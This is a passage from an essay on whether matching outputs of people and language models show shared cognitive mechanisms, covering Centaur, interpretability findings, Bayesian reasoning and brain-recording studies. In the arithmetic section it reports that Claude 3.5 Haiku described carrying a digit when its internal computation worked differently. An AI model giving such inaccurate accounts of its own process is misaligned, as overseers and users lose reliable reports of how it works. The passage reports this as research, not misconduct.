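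Both conclusions assume that only one kind of process leads to such an essay, but the student may have compared two historians and taken a side, memorised a model answer, or copied the chatbot. Rosa Cao of Stanford University raised a similar case in a public discussion, which Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) recount in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*. Two students pass an exam, one by cheating and the other by understanding the material. Both students are human, so the same result can come from different processes even without a machine.

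The likeness may also arise simply because LLMs learn from human writing, which includes plenty of essays about the First World War. Jake Russin, a researcher at Brown University, says in The Brown Daily Herald's *LLM reasoning has striking similarities with human cognition, Brown researchers find* (2026) that because training pushes LLMs to mimic people, it is hard to know whether human-like behaviour reflects shared principles or learned imitation. People may also pick up language from LLMs. *Sam Altman says people are starting to talk like AI* (Lake, 2025) reports Altman's impression that people are adopting the language of chatbots. The student may have picked up some of the phrasing this way, without copying any text.

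A teacher who believes that good essays require understanding, and that chatbots have none, faces a small version of the three-claim conflict when a chatbot writes a good one. The teacher could decide that the chatbot understands the war after all, or that people can write such an essay with understanding and chatbots can write it without. In the second case, the assignment doesn't show whether the writer understands the war, which is a good reason to set a different one. The LLMorphic conclusion is that the student had no understanding either, because the chatbot didn't need any.

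The teacher could ask the student why she gave the alliances more weight than the naval race. A student who had memorised the essay might struggle, so her answer would help show whether she had. It would help less in deciding whether she thinks like an LLM, because a good chatbot could probably answer the question too.

She might even admit that she put the essay together from half-remembered phrases the night before. Then the teacher's guess about this essay would be roughly right, and perhaps students write a lot of homework that way. But the teacher would have learned very little from one essay about how she chooses her friends or finds her way home.

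## When is likeness of output evidence of likeness of mechanism?

A student and a chatbot can write nearly the same essay by different means, so the similarity does not prove that they work alike. It may still be evidence that they do, and that evidence is stronger the less often systems that work differently would produce the same output.

### From behaviour back to mechanism

Cognitive scientists meet a professional version of the teacher's problem. They build artificial neural networks as models of the mind, compare them with human behaviour or brain activity, and then have to decide what a close match shows. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that much of the published reasoning fits this pattern:

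1. If a model correlates with data on human behaviour or brain activity, it does what humans do.
2. This model correlates with such data.
3. Therefore, this model does what humans do.

Here, "does what humans do" refers to the mechanism as well as the results. The argument is valid, but its first premise is false, and Guest and Martin doubt that anyone explicitly believes it. Scientists can defend roughly the converse, that if a model works as people do, it will behave as they do. But to infer from this that a model works as people do because it behaves as they do is to affirm the consequent. A car with a flat battery won't start, but we can't conclude that a car has a flat battery because it won't start, since it may be out of petrol.

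Researchers' reactions to failure also suggest that they don't fully believe behaviour settles whether a network works like a person. Changing a photograph's pixels in ways no person can see may cause an image-recognition network to label a panda as a gibbon. If behaviour settled the question, this error would count heavily against the network. Researchers tend to conclude instead that the network needs different training or an extra component, although they treat a match with human behaviour as support for the model.

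This reasoning goes from networks to brains, as LLMorphism does. Guest and Martin allow that a network might work exactly like human cognition, but its behaviour alone could not show that it does.

### One job, many methods

Very different mechanisms can do the same job, which philosophers call multiple realizability. Guest and Martin picture two identical-looking mantelpiece clocks, one with clockwork inside and the other with a microchip. Both tell the time, but you can't learn how one works by opening the other. It would likewise be a mistake to argue by analogy that digital clocks need winding because clockwork clocks do and both tell the time.

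The philosopher John Norton holds that facts about the subject, not the form of the argument, make an analogy reasonable. In an example that Guest and Martin take from him, if one sample of a chemical element melts at a certain temperature, so will the next, because an element is the same substance throughout. But one lump of wax is a poor guide to the melting point of another, which may be a different mixture. To reason from LLMs to people, we would need to know that fluent speakers are more like samples of an element than lumps of wax in how they produce language.

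In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block took multiple realizability to an extreme by imagining a machine that could pass the Turing test. Its programmers store every sensible conversation that could fit into, say, an hour. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that sentence and types the next line. After the judge replies, it finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on. The machine would talk as sensibly as its programmers, but it only looks up replies, and Block concluded that it has no intelligence of its own. In his view, whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

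Nobody could build Block's machine, which stores every sensible conversation. If a conversation offered just ten sensible choices at each of a hundred points, there would be 10^100 conversations to store, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Block needed the machine only to be logically possible, and that possibility shows that good conversation can't guarantee any particular inner process. But a machine that can't be built is not a serious rival explanation of how anyone actually talks. LLMs have far too little storage to hold every conversation, so they must produce their replies some other way.

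The neuroscientist David Marr described three levels at which we can explain an information-processing system. The highest level is what the system computes and why, which for a cash register is addition. The middle level is the procedure it uses and how it represents information, such as adding decimal digits from right to left with carrying. The lowest level is the physical device, which might be metal wheels, a microchip or a child with a pencil. Two systems can be alike at the highest level and differ at the other two. The claim that people and LLMs have the same cognitive architecture is mostly about the middle level.

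"Next-token predictor" describes a language model's goal and not its method. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case where the company's own researchers guessed the method wrong. They studied how one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, wrote the second line of a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". They found that the model represented possible rhymes before it began the line and then wrote towards "rabbit", though they had expected it to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end. When they removed the internal pattern for "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted the pattern for "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", which didn't rhyme.

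The system had therefore learned to plan several words ahead, even though its training consisted largely of predicting the next word. It still produced its line one word at a time, as a person does when reciting a poem. Someone who concludes from LLMs that people don't plan their sentences is assuming that LLMs don't plan theirs, which is false of at least this LLM.

### Two ways to add 36 and 59

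Most people learn at school to add numbers such as 36 and 59 in columns. Six and nine make 15, so you write 5 and carry 1. Then 3, 5 and the carried 1 make 9, so the answer is 95.

Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the same answer by a different method, without carrying a 1. Anthropic found two parallel paths inside the network, one estimating the sum and the other working out its last digit exactly. If the estimate is about 92 and the last digit is 5, the answer has to be 95.

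But when the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to work out for itself how to do the sums. Its explanation was thus another output that resembled a person's, and it misdescribed the mechanism. This makes it hard to settle the matter by asking, as the teacher did with the student, because a convincing account of how one reached an answer can also have more than one cause.

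People and Claude may still have something in common when they add. People can also estimate a sum and check its last digit, and some would add 60 to 36 and take away 1. Claude also appears to have memorised the sums of single digits, as many people have. Whether two methods count as the same depends on how detailed their descriptions are, so anyone claiming a shared mechanism needs to specify which steps are supposed to match.

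Anthropic says that its technique captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts, and that its tools may introduce some distortions. Claude 3.5 Haiku is also an old model now, and newer ones may add differently. Still, the finding is a real case of two methods producing the same answer, which no one could have discovered from the answer "95" alone.

### How much a match should count

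Logic shows only that a match falls short of proof. To find out how much it should change someone's mind, we need probabilities. Bayes's theorem gives the probability of a shared architecture after a match:

P(shared | match) = P(shared) × P(match | shared) / P(match)

P(match) is the overall probability of a match, whether or not the architecture is shared. How strongly a match supports shared architecture depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a match if the architecture is shared divided by the probability of a match if the architectures differ.

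Suppose, for illustration, that before seeing any output, someone thinks there is a 10% chance that people and LLMs share a cognitive architecture, and a 95% chance that their outputs would match if they did. The probability of a shared architecture after seeing a match then depends on how likely the outputs would be to match even if the architectures differed.

| Chance of a match if the architectures differ | Likelihood ratio | Chance of shared architecture after a match | After a mismatch |
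|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 91% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 3.2 | 26% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 1.06 | 10.5% | 5.3% |

Of 1,000 hypothetical pairs of systems in the top row, 100 share an architecture, and 95 of those produce matching output. Only 9 of the other 900 pairs match, so 95 of the 104 matching pairs, or about 91%, share an architecture. In the bottom row, 810 of the 900 pairs with different architectures match, so the figure falls to 95 out of 905, or about 10.5%.

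LLMs are much closer to the bottom row, at least for ordinary conversation. Since they learn by predicting human text, we should expect human-like text from them whatever procedures they learn. Researchers can also train for a match in other behaviour, as they did with Centaur, a language model that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments. The likeness can also change while the network's basic design stays the same. According to *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), LLMs become less human-like in later rounds of training, which adjust the weights of the same transformer.

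Someone who makes the reversed inference may be using the top row out of habit, from the days when only people could hold a conversation. It is a mistake to keep giving fluent language that much weight, but it should still count a little, since even in the bottom row the probability rises by half a percentage point.

Many resemblances between LLMs and people, each weak evidence of a shared mechanism, can add up to stronger evidence if they are independent. Ten independent matches, each with the bottom row's likelihood ratio, would raise the probability from 10% to about 16%. But if the same training on human text explains all ten, the last nine may add almost nothing.

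Someone with other reasons to think that people and LLMs work alike could start with a prior of 50% instead of 10%. The match in the bottom row would then raise their estimate only to 51%, so their belief would depend almost entirely on those other reasons rather than on fluency.

### Reverse inference in neuroscience

Neuroscientists had already debated "reverse inference" before Capraro used the phrase for the step from LLMs to people. In neuroscience, it means concluding from activity in a brain region that a particular mental process is under way. In 2011 the *New York Times* published "You Love Your iPhone. Literally.", an opinion piece by the marketing writer Martin Lindstrom, whose evidence included activity in the insular cortex. Russell Poldrack replied in a letter signed by 44 other neuroscientists. He pointed out that a brain region rarely corresponds to just one mental state,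 and that studies of decision making had linked the insular cortex more often with negative emotions than positive ones.

*Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (Poldrack, 2006) had already examined such inferences using Bayes's theorem and a large database of brain-imaging studies. They are not deductively valid, but they can provide some information, and they provide more when the brain region is more selective. Activity in a region that responds during many different tasks is weak evidence for any one of them. Even Broca's area, long known for its role in speech, was only moderately selective. Activity there raised an assumed 50% probability that a task involved language to about 69%.

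Fluent language, like activity in the insular cortex, can have more than one cause now that machines produce it too. Poldrack's remedy also applies here: ask how often the sign appears without the thing it is supposed to indicate. A database can give a rough answer for brain regions, but nobody has a comparable database of fluent systems with known cognitive architectures, so the 90% in the table remains a guess.

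Reverse inference can also suggest hypotheses to test. *Abductive reasoning in cognitive neuroscience* treats it as a form of abduction, reasoning from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. Guest and Martin note that abduction has the same logical form as affirming the consequent, and that it works only when there are good explanations to choose from. A scientist who sees an LLM talk can reasonably ask whether people do something similar, and then test the idea.

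### Why behaviour still counts

Some critics of AI go further and reject behaviour as evidence unless there is a theoretical reason to take it seriously. They are rightly worried that people are too quick to see minds in things. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, attributes this rule to several well-known sceptics, including Bender and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, and shows that it has a strange consequence.

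Take a cognitive ability, such as understanding language, and a feature that a sceptic considers important for it, such as symbol grounding, a connection between words and the things they refer to. On Rushing's reading, the sceptic holds that:

- passing a conversation test does not, by itself, change the probability that a system understands;
- if the system has grounding, passing makes understanding more likely;
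- if it lacks grounding, failing makes understanding less likely;
- among systems that pass, understanding is more likely in those with grounding.

Rushing proves that anyone who accepts all four must think grounding more likely in systems that fail the test than in those that pass.

Suppose, for illustration, that among systems with grounding, 90% of those that pass the test understand language, as do 60% of those that fail. Among systems without grounding, the figures are 30% and 10%. Passing is then evidence of understanding in both groups. It can make no difference overall only if grounding is much rarer among the systems that pass. For example, if 10% of those have grounding, 52% of the systems that fail must have it. Failing the test would then be evidence of grounding, which is implausible.

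The obvious way out is to say that behaviour is very weak evidence instead of none. Rushing argues that this leads to a dilemma. Let ε be the small amount by which passing raises the probability of the ability. A little algebra gives:

P(ability | pass) − P(ability | fail) = ε / P(fail)

If the right-hand side is close to zero, it hardly matters whether the system passes or fails, and Rushing thinks this usually leads back to something like the original absurdity. If it is not close to zero even though ε is tiny, failure must be very rare. Rushing finds that implausible too, because most things in the world do not answer questions or write poems.

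Among systems trained on human text, though, human-like behaviour is common. The bottom row of the earlier table covers this case if "the ability" is read as shared architecture. A match raises the probability by only half a percentage point, while a mismatch cuts it from 10% to about 5%. A match can therefore be much weaker evidence than a mismatch, without any contradiction. The other side of the dilemma is also less troubling than Rushing suggests, because someone who thinks grounding is very rare among machines can give behaviour little weight without having to treat failure as a sign of grounding.

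Rushing writes about whether AI systems have certain abilities, which is a different question from whether they work as people do. Behaviour is usually better evidence of ability than of mechanism. A clock that keeps good time can tell the time, whatever is inside it. Similarly, a model that solves unfamiliar mathematics problems has some ability to solve them, even if no person would solve them that way.

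The computer scientist Ellie Pavlick, whom Rushing quotes, argues that until we know how LLMs work, we can't assert either that their internal processing resembles ours or that it doesn't. Rejecting the reversed inference therefore does not show that people and LLMs are different inside.

### Goats, Greater Boston and substrates

de Wynter (2026), in *If LLMs Have Human-Like Attributes, Then So Does Age of Empires II*, approaches the problem through a strategy game. Adrian de Wynter, a researcher at Microsoft and the University of York, used the game's map editor to build a tiny neural network in which goats carry the signals. A goat on grass stands for 0 and a goat on a bridge stands for 1. The network computes the logical function AND, giving 1 only when both inputs are 1. De Wynter also proved that an idealised version of the game could carry out any computation a computer can.

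In principle, then, an LLM could run in the game. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft researcher builds a working neural network out of goats*, de Wynter also imagines the 667,000 people of Greater Boston working through a language model's calculations by text message. Their answers would match the chatbot's, but few people would say that Boston felt empathy because the answers sounded empathetic. De Wynter concludes that the human-like attributes people find in LLMs are "empirically non-unique", since the same calculations in another medium would give the same answers but leave a different impression. He takes no position on whether LLMs have such attributes.

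He has built something much smaller than the title suggests. *A Perceptron in Age of Empires II*, his page about the project, shows a working network with two one-bit inputs. He had tested the training circuit in other software but had not finished scripting it in the game. No language model has run in the game. The conclusion about LLMs depends on the proof, and the goats are an illustration.

The argument works well against first impressions. If the same calculations seem like a mind in a chat window but not in a field of goats, then the impression depends partly on the presentation. The argument is less useful for questions about mechanism, because the goats would follow the same procedure as the chatbot and differ only in the physical medium, which is Marr's lowest level. The clocks and the two ways of adding are better examples of different procedures producing the same output.

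The Boston example also gives no reason to deny that LLMs have human-like attributes. Someone who thinks that the right computation is enough for a mind will accept that Boston would have one. A commenter on Language Log's *Annals of Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that if Claude is conscious in a data centre, it is conscious on any slower system that runs the same program. In the 1970s, Block used a similar thought experiment, in which the population of China imitates a brain, to object to the view that the right organisation is enough for a mind. Philosophers still disagree about whether his objection succeeds. If the strangeness of the Boston example did count against LLMs having human-like attributes, it would count equally against a simulated human brain having them.

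De Wynter also criticizes the method of many recent AI papers, 57% of which, by his count of 315, assumed that LLMs have human-like traits. He argues that an experiment based on this assumption is either circular or, if the result is negative, uninformative, because either the assumption or the experiment could be at fault. This is fair criticism of a study that would have reported fear or morality whatever the model did. But scientists routinely assume a hypothesis to work out what it predicts, and that is not circular if the prediction can fail. In any science, a negative result may have several explanations and still make the hypothesis less likely.

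He sensibly advises researchers to set explicit criteria for measuring an attribute and to begin by assuming that an LLM is nothing special. The same discipline would help anyone who says that people are like LLMs. They could start by naming an observation they would not expect if people worked in some other way.

### More revealing comparisons

The most useful observations are ones that training on human text would not produce anyway.

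Errors often reveal more about mechanism than correct answers do. Every sound method of subtracting 38 from 52 gives 14. A child who answers 26 has probably taken the smaller digit from the larger in each column. If two systems make the same unusual mistakes on the same problems, they may well be following similar procedures. Common mistakes are weaker evidence that an LLM works like a person, because its training text contains people's misspellings and misconceptions.

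Timing can provide evidence about mechanism because text contains little record of how long people took to think. In 1966 the psychologist Saul Sternberg showed people short lists of digits and then asked whether a particular digit had been on the list. Each extra item added about 38 milliseconds to their response time, which suggested that they checked the items one by one. Other psychologists later showed that some kinds of simultaneous search could produce the same pattern, so timing does not settle the mechanism either. A standard transformer passes every token through the same number of layers, so its time per token depends little on how hard the problem is. Researchers studying LLMs therefore have to choose a substitute, such as the length of the model's written reasoning, and explain why it should correspond to human thinking time.

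Two systems can also learn the same skill in different ways. Many children who already say "went" start saying "goed" for a while, apparently because they have picked up the regular rule. In 1986 the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland reported a small neural network that went through a similar phase as it learned past tenses. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince objected that the phase began when the researchers abruptly switched from ten common verbs to a much longer list of mostly regular ones. Children's experience does not change so suddenly. Similar stages of learning are good evidence of a similar mechanism only if the learners were given similar examples in a similar order.

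Two methods that give the same answers to familiar problems may give different answers to unfamiliar ones. In a standard false-belief test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the question is where Sally will look for it. The test is so well known that a model could have learned the answer from descriptions of it. A tester might therefore make the basket transparent, so that Sally can see that the marble is gone. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that LLMs pass many tests of this general kind, but that small changes can still make them fail, and that what they say sometimes fits poorly with what they do as agents. People may also get altered questions wrong, so testers need to check whether the same changes cause errors in both people and models.

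Interventions test a proposed mechanism most directly. Claude answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. It could have memorised that answer, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the state's capital. Anthropic's researchers replaced the model's internal pattern for Texas with the one for California, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model was using the intermediate step.

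Nobody can make such a precise change inside a person. Researchers can stimulate parts of the brain or study people with brain injuries, but neither method lets them replace a person's idea of Texas with their idea of California. Comparing Claude with people requires a detailed account of how each gets from Dallas to Austin, and the human account is harder to obtain.

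## What do direct comparisons of people and language models show?

Researchers have compared people and language models by their answers, errors, timing, internal activity and ways of learning. The most ambitious comparison uses Centaur, a language model trained to predict what people do in psychology experiments. Psychologists have argued over what its success means since *Nature* published the results in July 2025.

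### Centaur

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues turned 160 psychology experiments into plain text. In one transcript, a participant is instructed to choose repeatedly between slot machines B and C, presses C and loses 8 points, then presses B and gets nothing, and so on. The dataset, Psych-101, holds about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people.

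The researchers started with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, froze its weights and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the original number. They trained the new weights to predict each human choice from the transcript up to that point, using the same logarithmic penalty as in pretraining. The transcripts also included instructions and outcomes, but only predictions of human choices counted towards the penalty.

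For the main test, the team held back a tenth of the participants. Centaur's average penalty on their choices was 0.44, the score a model would get by giving every actual choice a probability of 64%. Models that psychologists had designed for particular kinds of task averaged 0.56, and Centaur beat them in all but one experiment.

The team also tested Centaur on experiments that were not in Psych-101. One was a version of the two-step task with a story about magic carpets. Psych-101 did include the spaceship version, in which a player picks one of two ships, each of which flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30% of the time. The player then picks one of two aliens on that planet, who may or may not hand over treasure. Suppose a ship goes to the wrong planet and the player finds treasure there. A player who repeats whatever led to treasure will take the same ship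 again, which psychologists call model-free learning. A player who thinks about the route will switch, because the other ship usually flies to that planet. Psychologists call this model-based learning, and people differ in how much they rely on each kind.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Two-step task with magic carpets | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
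| Slot-machine task with a third option added | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic questions | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Lower scores are better, and only scores in the same row are comparable because the tasks offer different numbers of options.

Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, recalls that the team initially presented Centaur as the first true unified model of human cognition, then softened the claim when they published. Binz told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur does not yet point to a new theory of the mind. In the same article, Olivia Guest, who objects to this kind of inference, called prediction "a red herring". Russell Poldrack, who had warned neuroscientists about reverse inference, was impressed that one model could do so many tasks the way a human subject does.

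### Predicting a player and playing the game

Predicting a real player's next move can be much easier than playing like one. Suppose someone presses B 30 times and then C 30 times. A program that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be wrong only once after the first move, but if it played by itself, it would press the same button forever. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) used a similar example in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* to explain why they wanted to see Centaur play.

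In the first task, one slot machine paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and after 50 trials the odds swapped. Some runs of Centaur never changed machines, and others seemed to choose almost at random. Ordinary Llama predicted choices less well than Centaur but adapted to the swap more convincingly. Both models were meant to resemble a simulated player, so this result is weaker evidence about people.

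The second task used human data. Players had either one or six free choices between two machines, and people explore more when they have more choices left. Centaur did not reproduce this effect. Yet Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play this task by itself and reported rewards and exploration close to people's. Both results may be right, since a model can match people on a summary score without making its choices in the same pattern. Binz's team compared total reward and an overall measure of exploration, while Namazova and colleagues looked at how often players chose the better machine as their remaining choices ran down.

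Centaur also did badly on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not part of its training. Players must work out an unstated rule and notice when it changes. Centaur stuck to an old rule or lost track of the right one far more often than people did.

Centaur's memory may also be unlike a person's. Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues tested its short-term memory and reaction times and found both very different from people's, according to University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. It could recall 256 digits, whereas people typically manage about seven. The broader objection in *Centaur: A model without a theory* is that nothing in Centaur imposes even the most basic limits of human cognition. If an experiment is changed so that a person would reach those limits, Centaur may exceed them.

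### The dispute over shortcuts

A model could also predict people's choices from their earlier choices, without understanding the experiment. For example, someone who has just pressed C four times may well press it again, whatever the buttons do. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (Xie and Zhu, 2025) raised this possibility, and *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) tested it on four of the tasks where Centaur predicts people's choices best.

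Liu and Ding tested Centaur on prompts with no instructions, prompts with only the participants' past choices, and prompts whose instructions were replaced by an order to answer "J" every time. Centaur still beat the specialised models on two of the four tasks when it had only past choices, and on all four when only the instructions were removed or replaced. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions, though it did predict people best when it had the whole text.

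The misleading instruction is a weaker test than it looks. Centaur is designed to predict a participant's choices, and the rest of the transcript shows that the participant isn't pressing J every time. A person asked to guess the next choice would probably ignore the instruction too. Liu and Ding measured how well Centaur predicted human choices, right or wrong, although Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* gives the impression that it went on choosing the correct answers.

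Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a broader test. They trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101 and used eight of them to measure how much predictive success survives when part of the text is missing:

retention = (ln *k* − penalty with text missing) / (ln *k* − penalty with full text)

Here *k* is the number of options, and ln *k* is the penalty for guessing at random, which is about 0.69 for two options. If removing some text raises a model's penalty from 0.50 to 0.53, the model keeps 0.16/0.19, or about 84%, of its advantage over guessing.

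Across 27 experiments, average retention without instructions was also 84%, which agrees with Liu and Ding's finding that instructions matter little. But when Oh and Gobet also replaced what participants saw and the results they got with vague phrases such as "a shape" or "some points", retention fell to −12%, worse than guessing. With only past choices left, it was −26%. Past choices alone are therefore not enough in general, even if they help a lot on some tasks. Oh and Gobet did not test Centaur itself, but the models they tested had the same kind of training.

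With enough trainable weights, a model with only 0.6 billion parameters could match Oh and Gobet's reproduction of Centaur on familiar experiments. On new experiments, larger models did much better. Oh and Gobet think such models are useful for estimating how much of people's behaviour is predictable at all, and so how much a proper theory still has to explain. They do not regard the models themselves as theories of cognition.

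Live Science asked the Centaur team about Liu and Ding's study but had no response by publication. A later paper by a larger group led by Binz, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, provides evidence on whether Centaur only works on familiar material, though it is not a reply to the critics. On new tasks, Centaur again predicted people's behavior better than its base model did, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations.

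The paper's main finding, which matters more for LLMorphism, is that the later training that turns a base model into an assistant makes it less human-like. The effect is strongest in language and reasoning experiments, and it is larger in newer models. Binz's group suggests that training for correct answers may overwrite the habits and biases that models learn from human text. If so, the chatbots people use are less human-like than the base models behind them.

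### LAPITHS and the ascription fallacy

In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) present a framework aimed at what they call the ascription fallacy, which is concluding that an AI system works like people because it performs like them. For this idea, they cite a 2025 paper that Capraro co-wrote. The error about machines can lead to an error about people, because a researcher who believes that the AI system Centaur works as we do may use its inner workings to explain ours.

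The framework scores a model on how many kinds of task it can do, how closely it matches human performance and whether it has the mechanisms that psychologists think people use. For the two-step task, Da Pelo and colleagues chose four requirements:

- learning immediately from each result;
- working out the value of a ship from where it is likely to go;
- holding information in memory between the first choice and the reward;
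- having a limited memory, as people do.

Centaur met only the requirement to hold information in memory. It scored 0.17 out of 1 for mechanism and 0.96 for matching performance.

These scores are only as good as the judgements behind them. Centaur fails the first requirement because its weights don't change during the task, yet each result enters its transcript and can affect its next choice. Someone could reasonably call that learning. On the second requirement, a player who reasons about routes works out the value of a ship like this:

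value of ship = Σ (chance of reaching each planet × value of that planet)

If the usual planet is worth 0.6 and the other 0.2, the ship is worth 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48. Da Pelo and colleagues say that Centaur has no explicit representation of the 0.7 and 0.3 chances, but they did not look inside the model to check. Anthropic found an explicit step from Dallas to Texas inside Claude, although nobody had written one into it.

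They wanted to show that ordinary LLMs could match Centaur on the two-step task without its special training. They gave five models a file about the task's rewards to consult. Centaur's penalty was 0.51. The best of the five, Llama 4 Maverick, had a penalty of about 0.54, followed by GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o at about 0.55, Gemini 2.5 Pro at about 0.56 and DeepSeek-R1 at about 0.58.

The file listed which aliens would give treasure on each trial, something no human player could know. When the researchers removed the current trial's rewards, the penalty rose to 0.669 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.688 for GPT-5.1, close to the score of about 0.693 for guessing. The models had done well mainly because they had the answers. Da Pelo and colleagues acknowledge that the models' scores are not strictly comparable with Centaur's, which were calculated differently. The lack of a significant difference between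 Centaur and Llama 4 Maverick (p ≈ 0.095) also does not show that they are equally good.

The experiment illustrates, perhaps more clearly than its designers intended, that a model can match human choices well by using information people never had, but it does not show that Centaur's own success is easy to reproduce.

A better comparison would look at how people and models reach the same verdict. Edoardo Loru and colleagues tried this in 2025 with judgements of news sources' reliability. They compared six LLMs' ratings with experts' ratings. They also had models and non-expert volunteers follow the same procedure, which was to choose criteria, look at content from a site and justify a verdict. The models' verdicts largely agreed with the experts', but models and people used different criteria. Loru and colleagues suspect that the models rely on associations between words and can mistake the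 style of reliable writing for reliability.

That is good evidence that models and people approach the task differently, at least as seen from outside. It is less direct evidence about mechanism, because stated criteria can be as misleading as Claude's account of adding by carrying the 1.

### Timing and reading

People take longer over choices they find uncertain. Psychologists call one version of this Hick's law, and measure uncertainty by entropy:

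entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*

Here *p* is the probability of each option. Entropy is about 0.69 for two equally likely options and about 0.33 for a 90–10 split. Binz and colleagues calculated entropies from Centaur's predictions and compared them with nearly 4 million human response times. A statistical model using Centaur's entropies accounted for 87% of the variation in response times, compared with 75% using Llama's and 77% using the specialised models'. Part of each figure comes from stable differences, such as some people being slower than others, so the 87% is not due to Centaur alone.

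Da Pelo and colleagues object that these entropies come from Centaur's predicted choices and carry no separate information about decision time. They are right that Centaur does not slow down over a hard choice as a person does. The result is useful because it shows that people hesitate where their choices are hard to predict, but it provides little evidence about whether people and Centaur share a process.

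People tend to spend longer reading words that a language model rates as improbable. The model's probabilities predict reading times well for ordinary text, but much less well for sentences that readers at first misread. In "The suspect sent the file deserved further investigation", most readers take "sent" as the main verb and have to backtrack at "deserved". When Kuan-Jung Huang and colleagues tested about 2,000 people on several kinds of difficult sentence in 2024, the models' word probabilities greatly underestimated how much these sentences slowed readers down. Readers seem to do extra work that next-word probability does not capture.

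Memory may be part of that work. People often miss the mistake in "The key to the cabinets are on the table" because "cabinets" interferes when they look back for the subject. In 2021 Soo Hyun Ryu and Richard Lewis found something similar in GPT-2, an early language model. The model gave the wrong verb a higher probability when a plural noun came before it, and parts of its attention mechanism spread over both nouns. Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler later found that measures taken from GPT-2's attention helped to predict reading times even after they accounted for how improbable each word was.

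This is some of the better evidence for a partial likeness, because it links a particular kind of human mistake to a particular operation in the model. But the likeness is only in how people and models find an earlier word. A transformer keeps a separate record of every word within the span of text it can handle, while human readers quickly forget the exact wording.

### Brain activity

To test whether training had made Centaur's inner workings more human, Binz and colleagues used brain scans from 94 people playing the two-step task. They trained a simple statistical model to predict brain activity from the numbers inside Centaur as it processed each game. Centaur's numbers predicted the scans better than Llama's, and far better than those of a conventional cognitive model. In a second test, on five people reading short sentences, Centaur's advantage over Llama was tiny. It was not significant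 in any single layer of the network, but barely reached significance when the team pooled the layers.

Da Pelo and colleagues responded with their own test. They asked LLMs to write down predicted activity for 14 brain regions at each step of the game, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's predictions had an average correlation of 0.93 with real scans. Centaur's best figure was around 0.37, but the two correlations measure different things, and Centaur's researchers had set themselves a harder task. Da Pelo and colleagues had given their models an example of the pattern across the 14 regions. If some regions are usually more active than others, a model could get a high correlation by copying the example every time, without predicting how brain activity changes from one choice to the next. Da Pelo and colleagues accept that this may explain part of their result.

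Their method was already in use in 2021, when Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with brain recordings of people reading or listening to language. In two of the three datasets, the best models accounted for nearly all the variation that any model could be expected to explain. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to match the recordings better. Da Pelo and colleagues point out that Schrimpf's team cautiously described the models as simplified approximations of some aspects of language processing.

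In 2022, Ariel Goldstein and colleagues recorded from electrodes in the brains of nine people with epilepsy who were listening to a half-hour podcast. They found signals related to the next word before the speaker had said it, and argued that brains and language models both continually predict the next word.

Both findings now look less decisive. Brain scans taken seconds apart resemble each other, so if researchers split neighbouring scans between the training and test sets, a model can score well without capturing anything about language. Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues showed in 2024 that, with this kind of split, a trivial measure of closeness in time beat the LLMs on datasets that Schrimpf's team had used. Goldstein's result has a similar problem, because neighbouring words in natural speech are related, so a signal about the current word contains information about the next one. Inés Schönmann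 and colleagues found in 2025 that even the sound of the speech, which cannot predict anything, showed this apparent anticipation.

Other evidence shows that people predict upcoming words, but it is uncertain whether prediction is the reason language models match brain recordings. Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth found that the model layers best at predicting the next word match the brain less well than other layers do. They think language models fit brain data because the models capture many features of language at once, which any system that processes language might need to do. That would still be a similarity between people and language models, but a more general one than believers in LLMorphism have in mind.

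### Learning

A person can learn a new game in an afternoon and still know it next year. An LLM can learn a new task from examples in its prompt, but this doesn't change its weights, so it won't keep what it learned in a new conversation without those examples. Lasting learning requires further training. Jake Russin, Ellie Pavlick and Michael Frank of Brown University have asked whether these two kinds of learning, from a prompt and from training, resemble two kinds in people.

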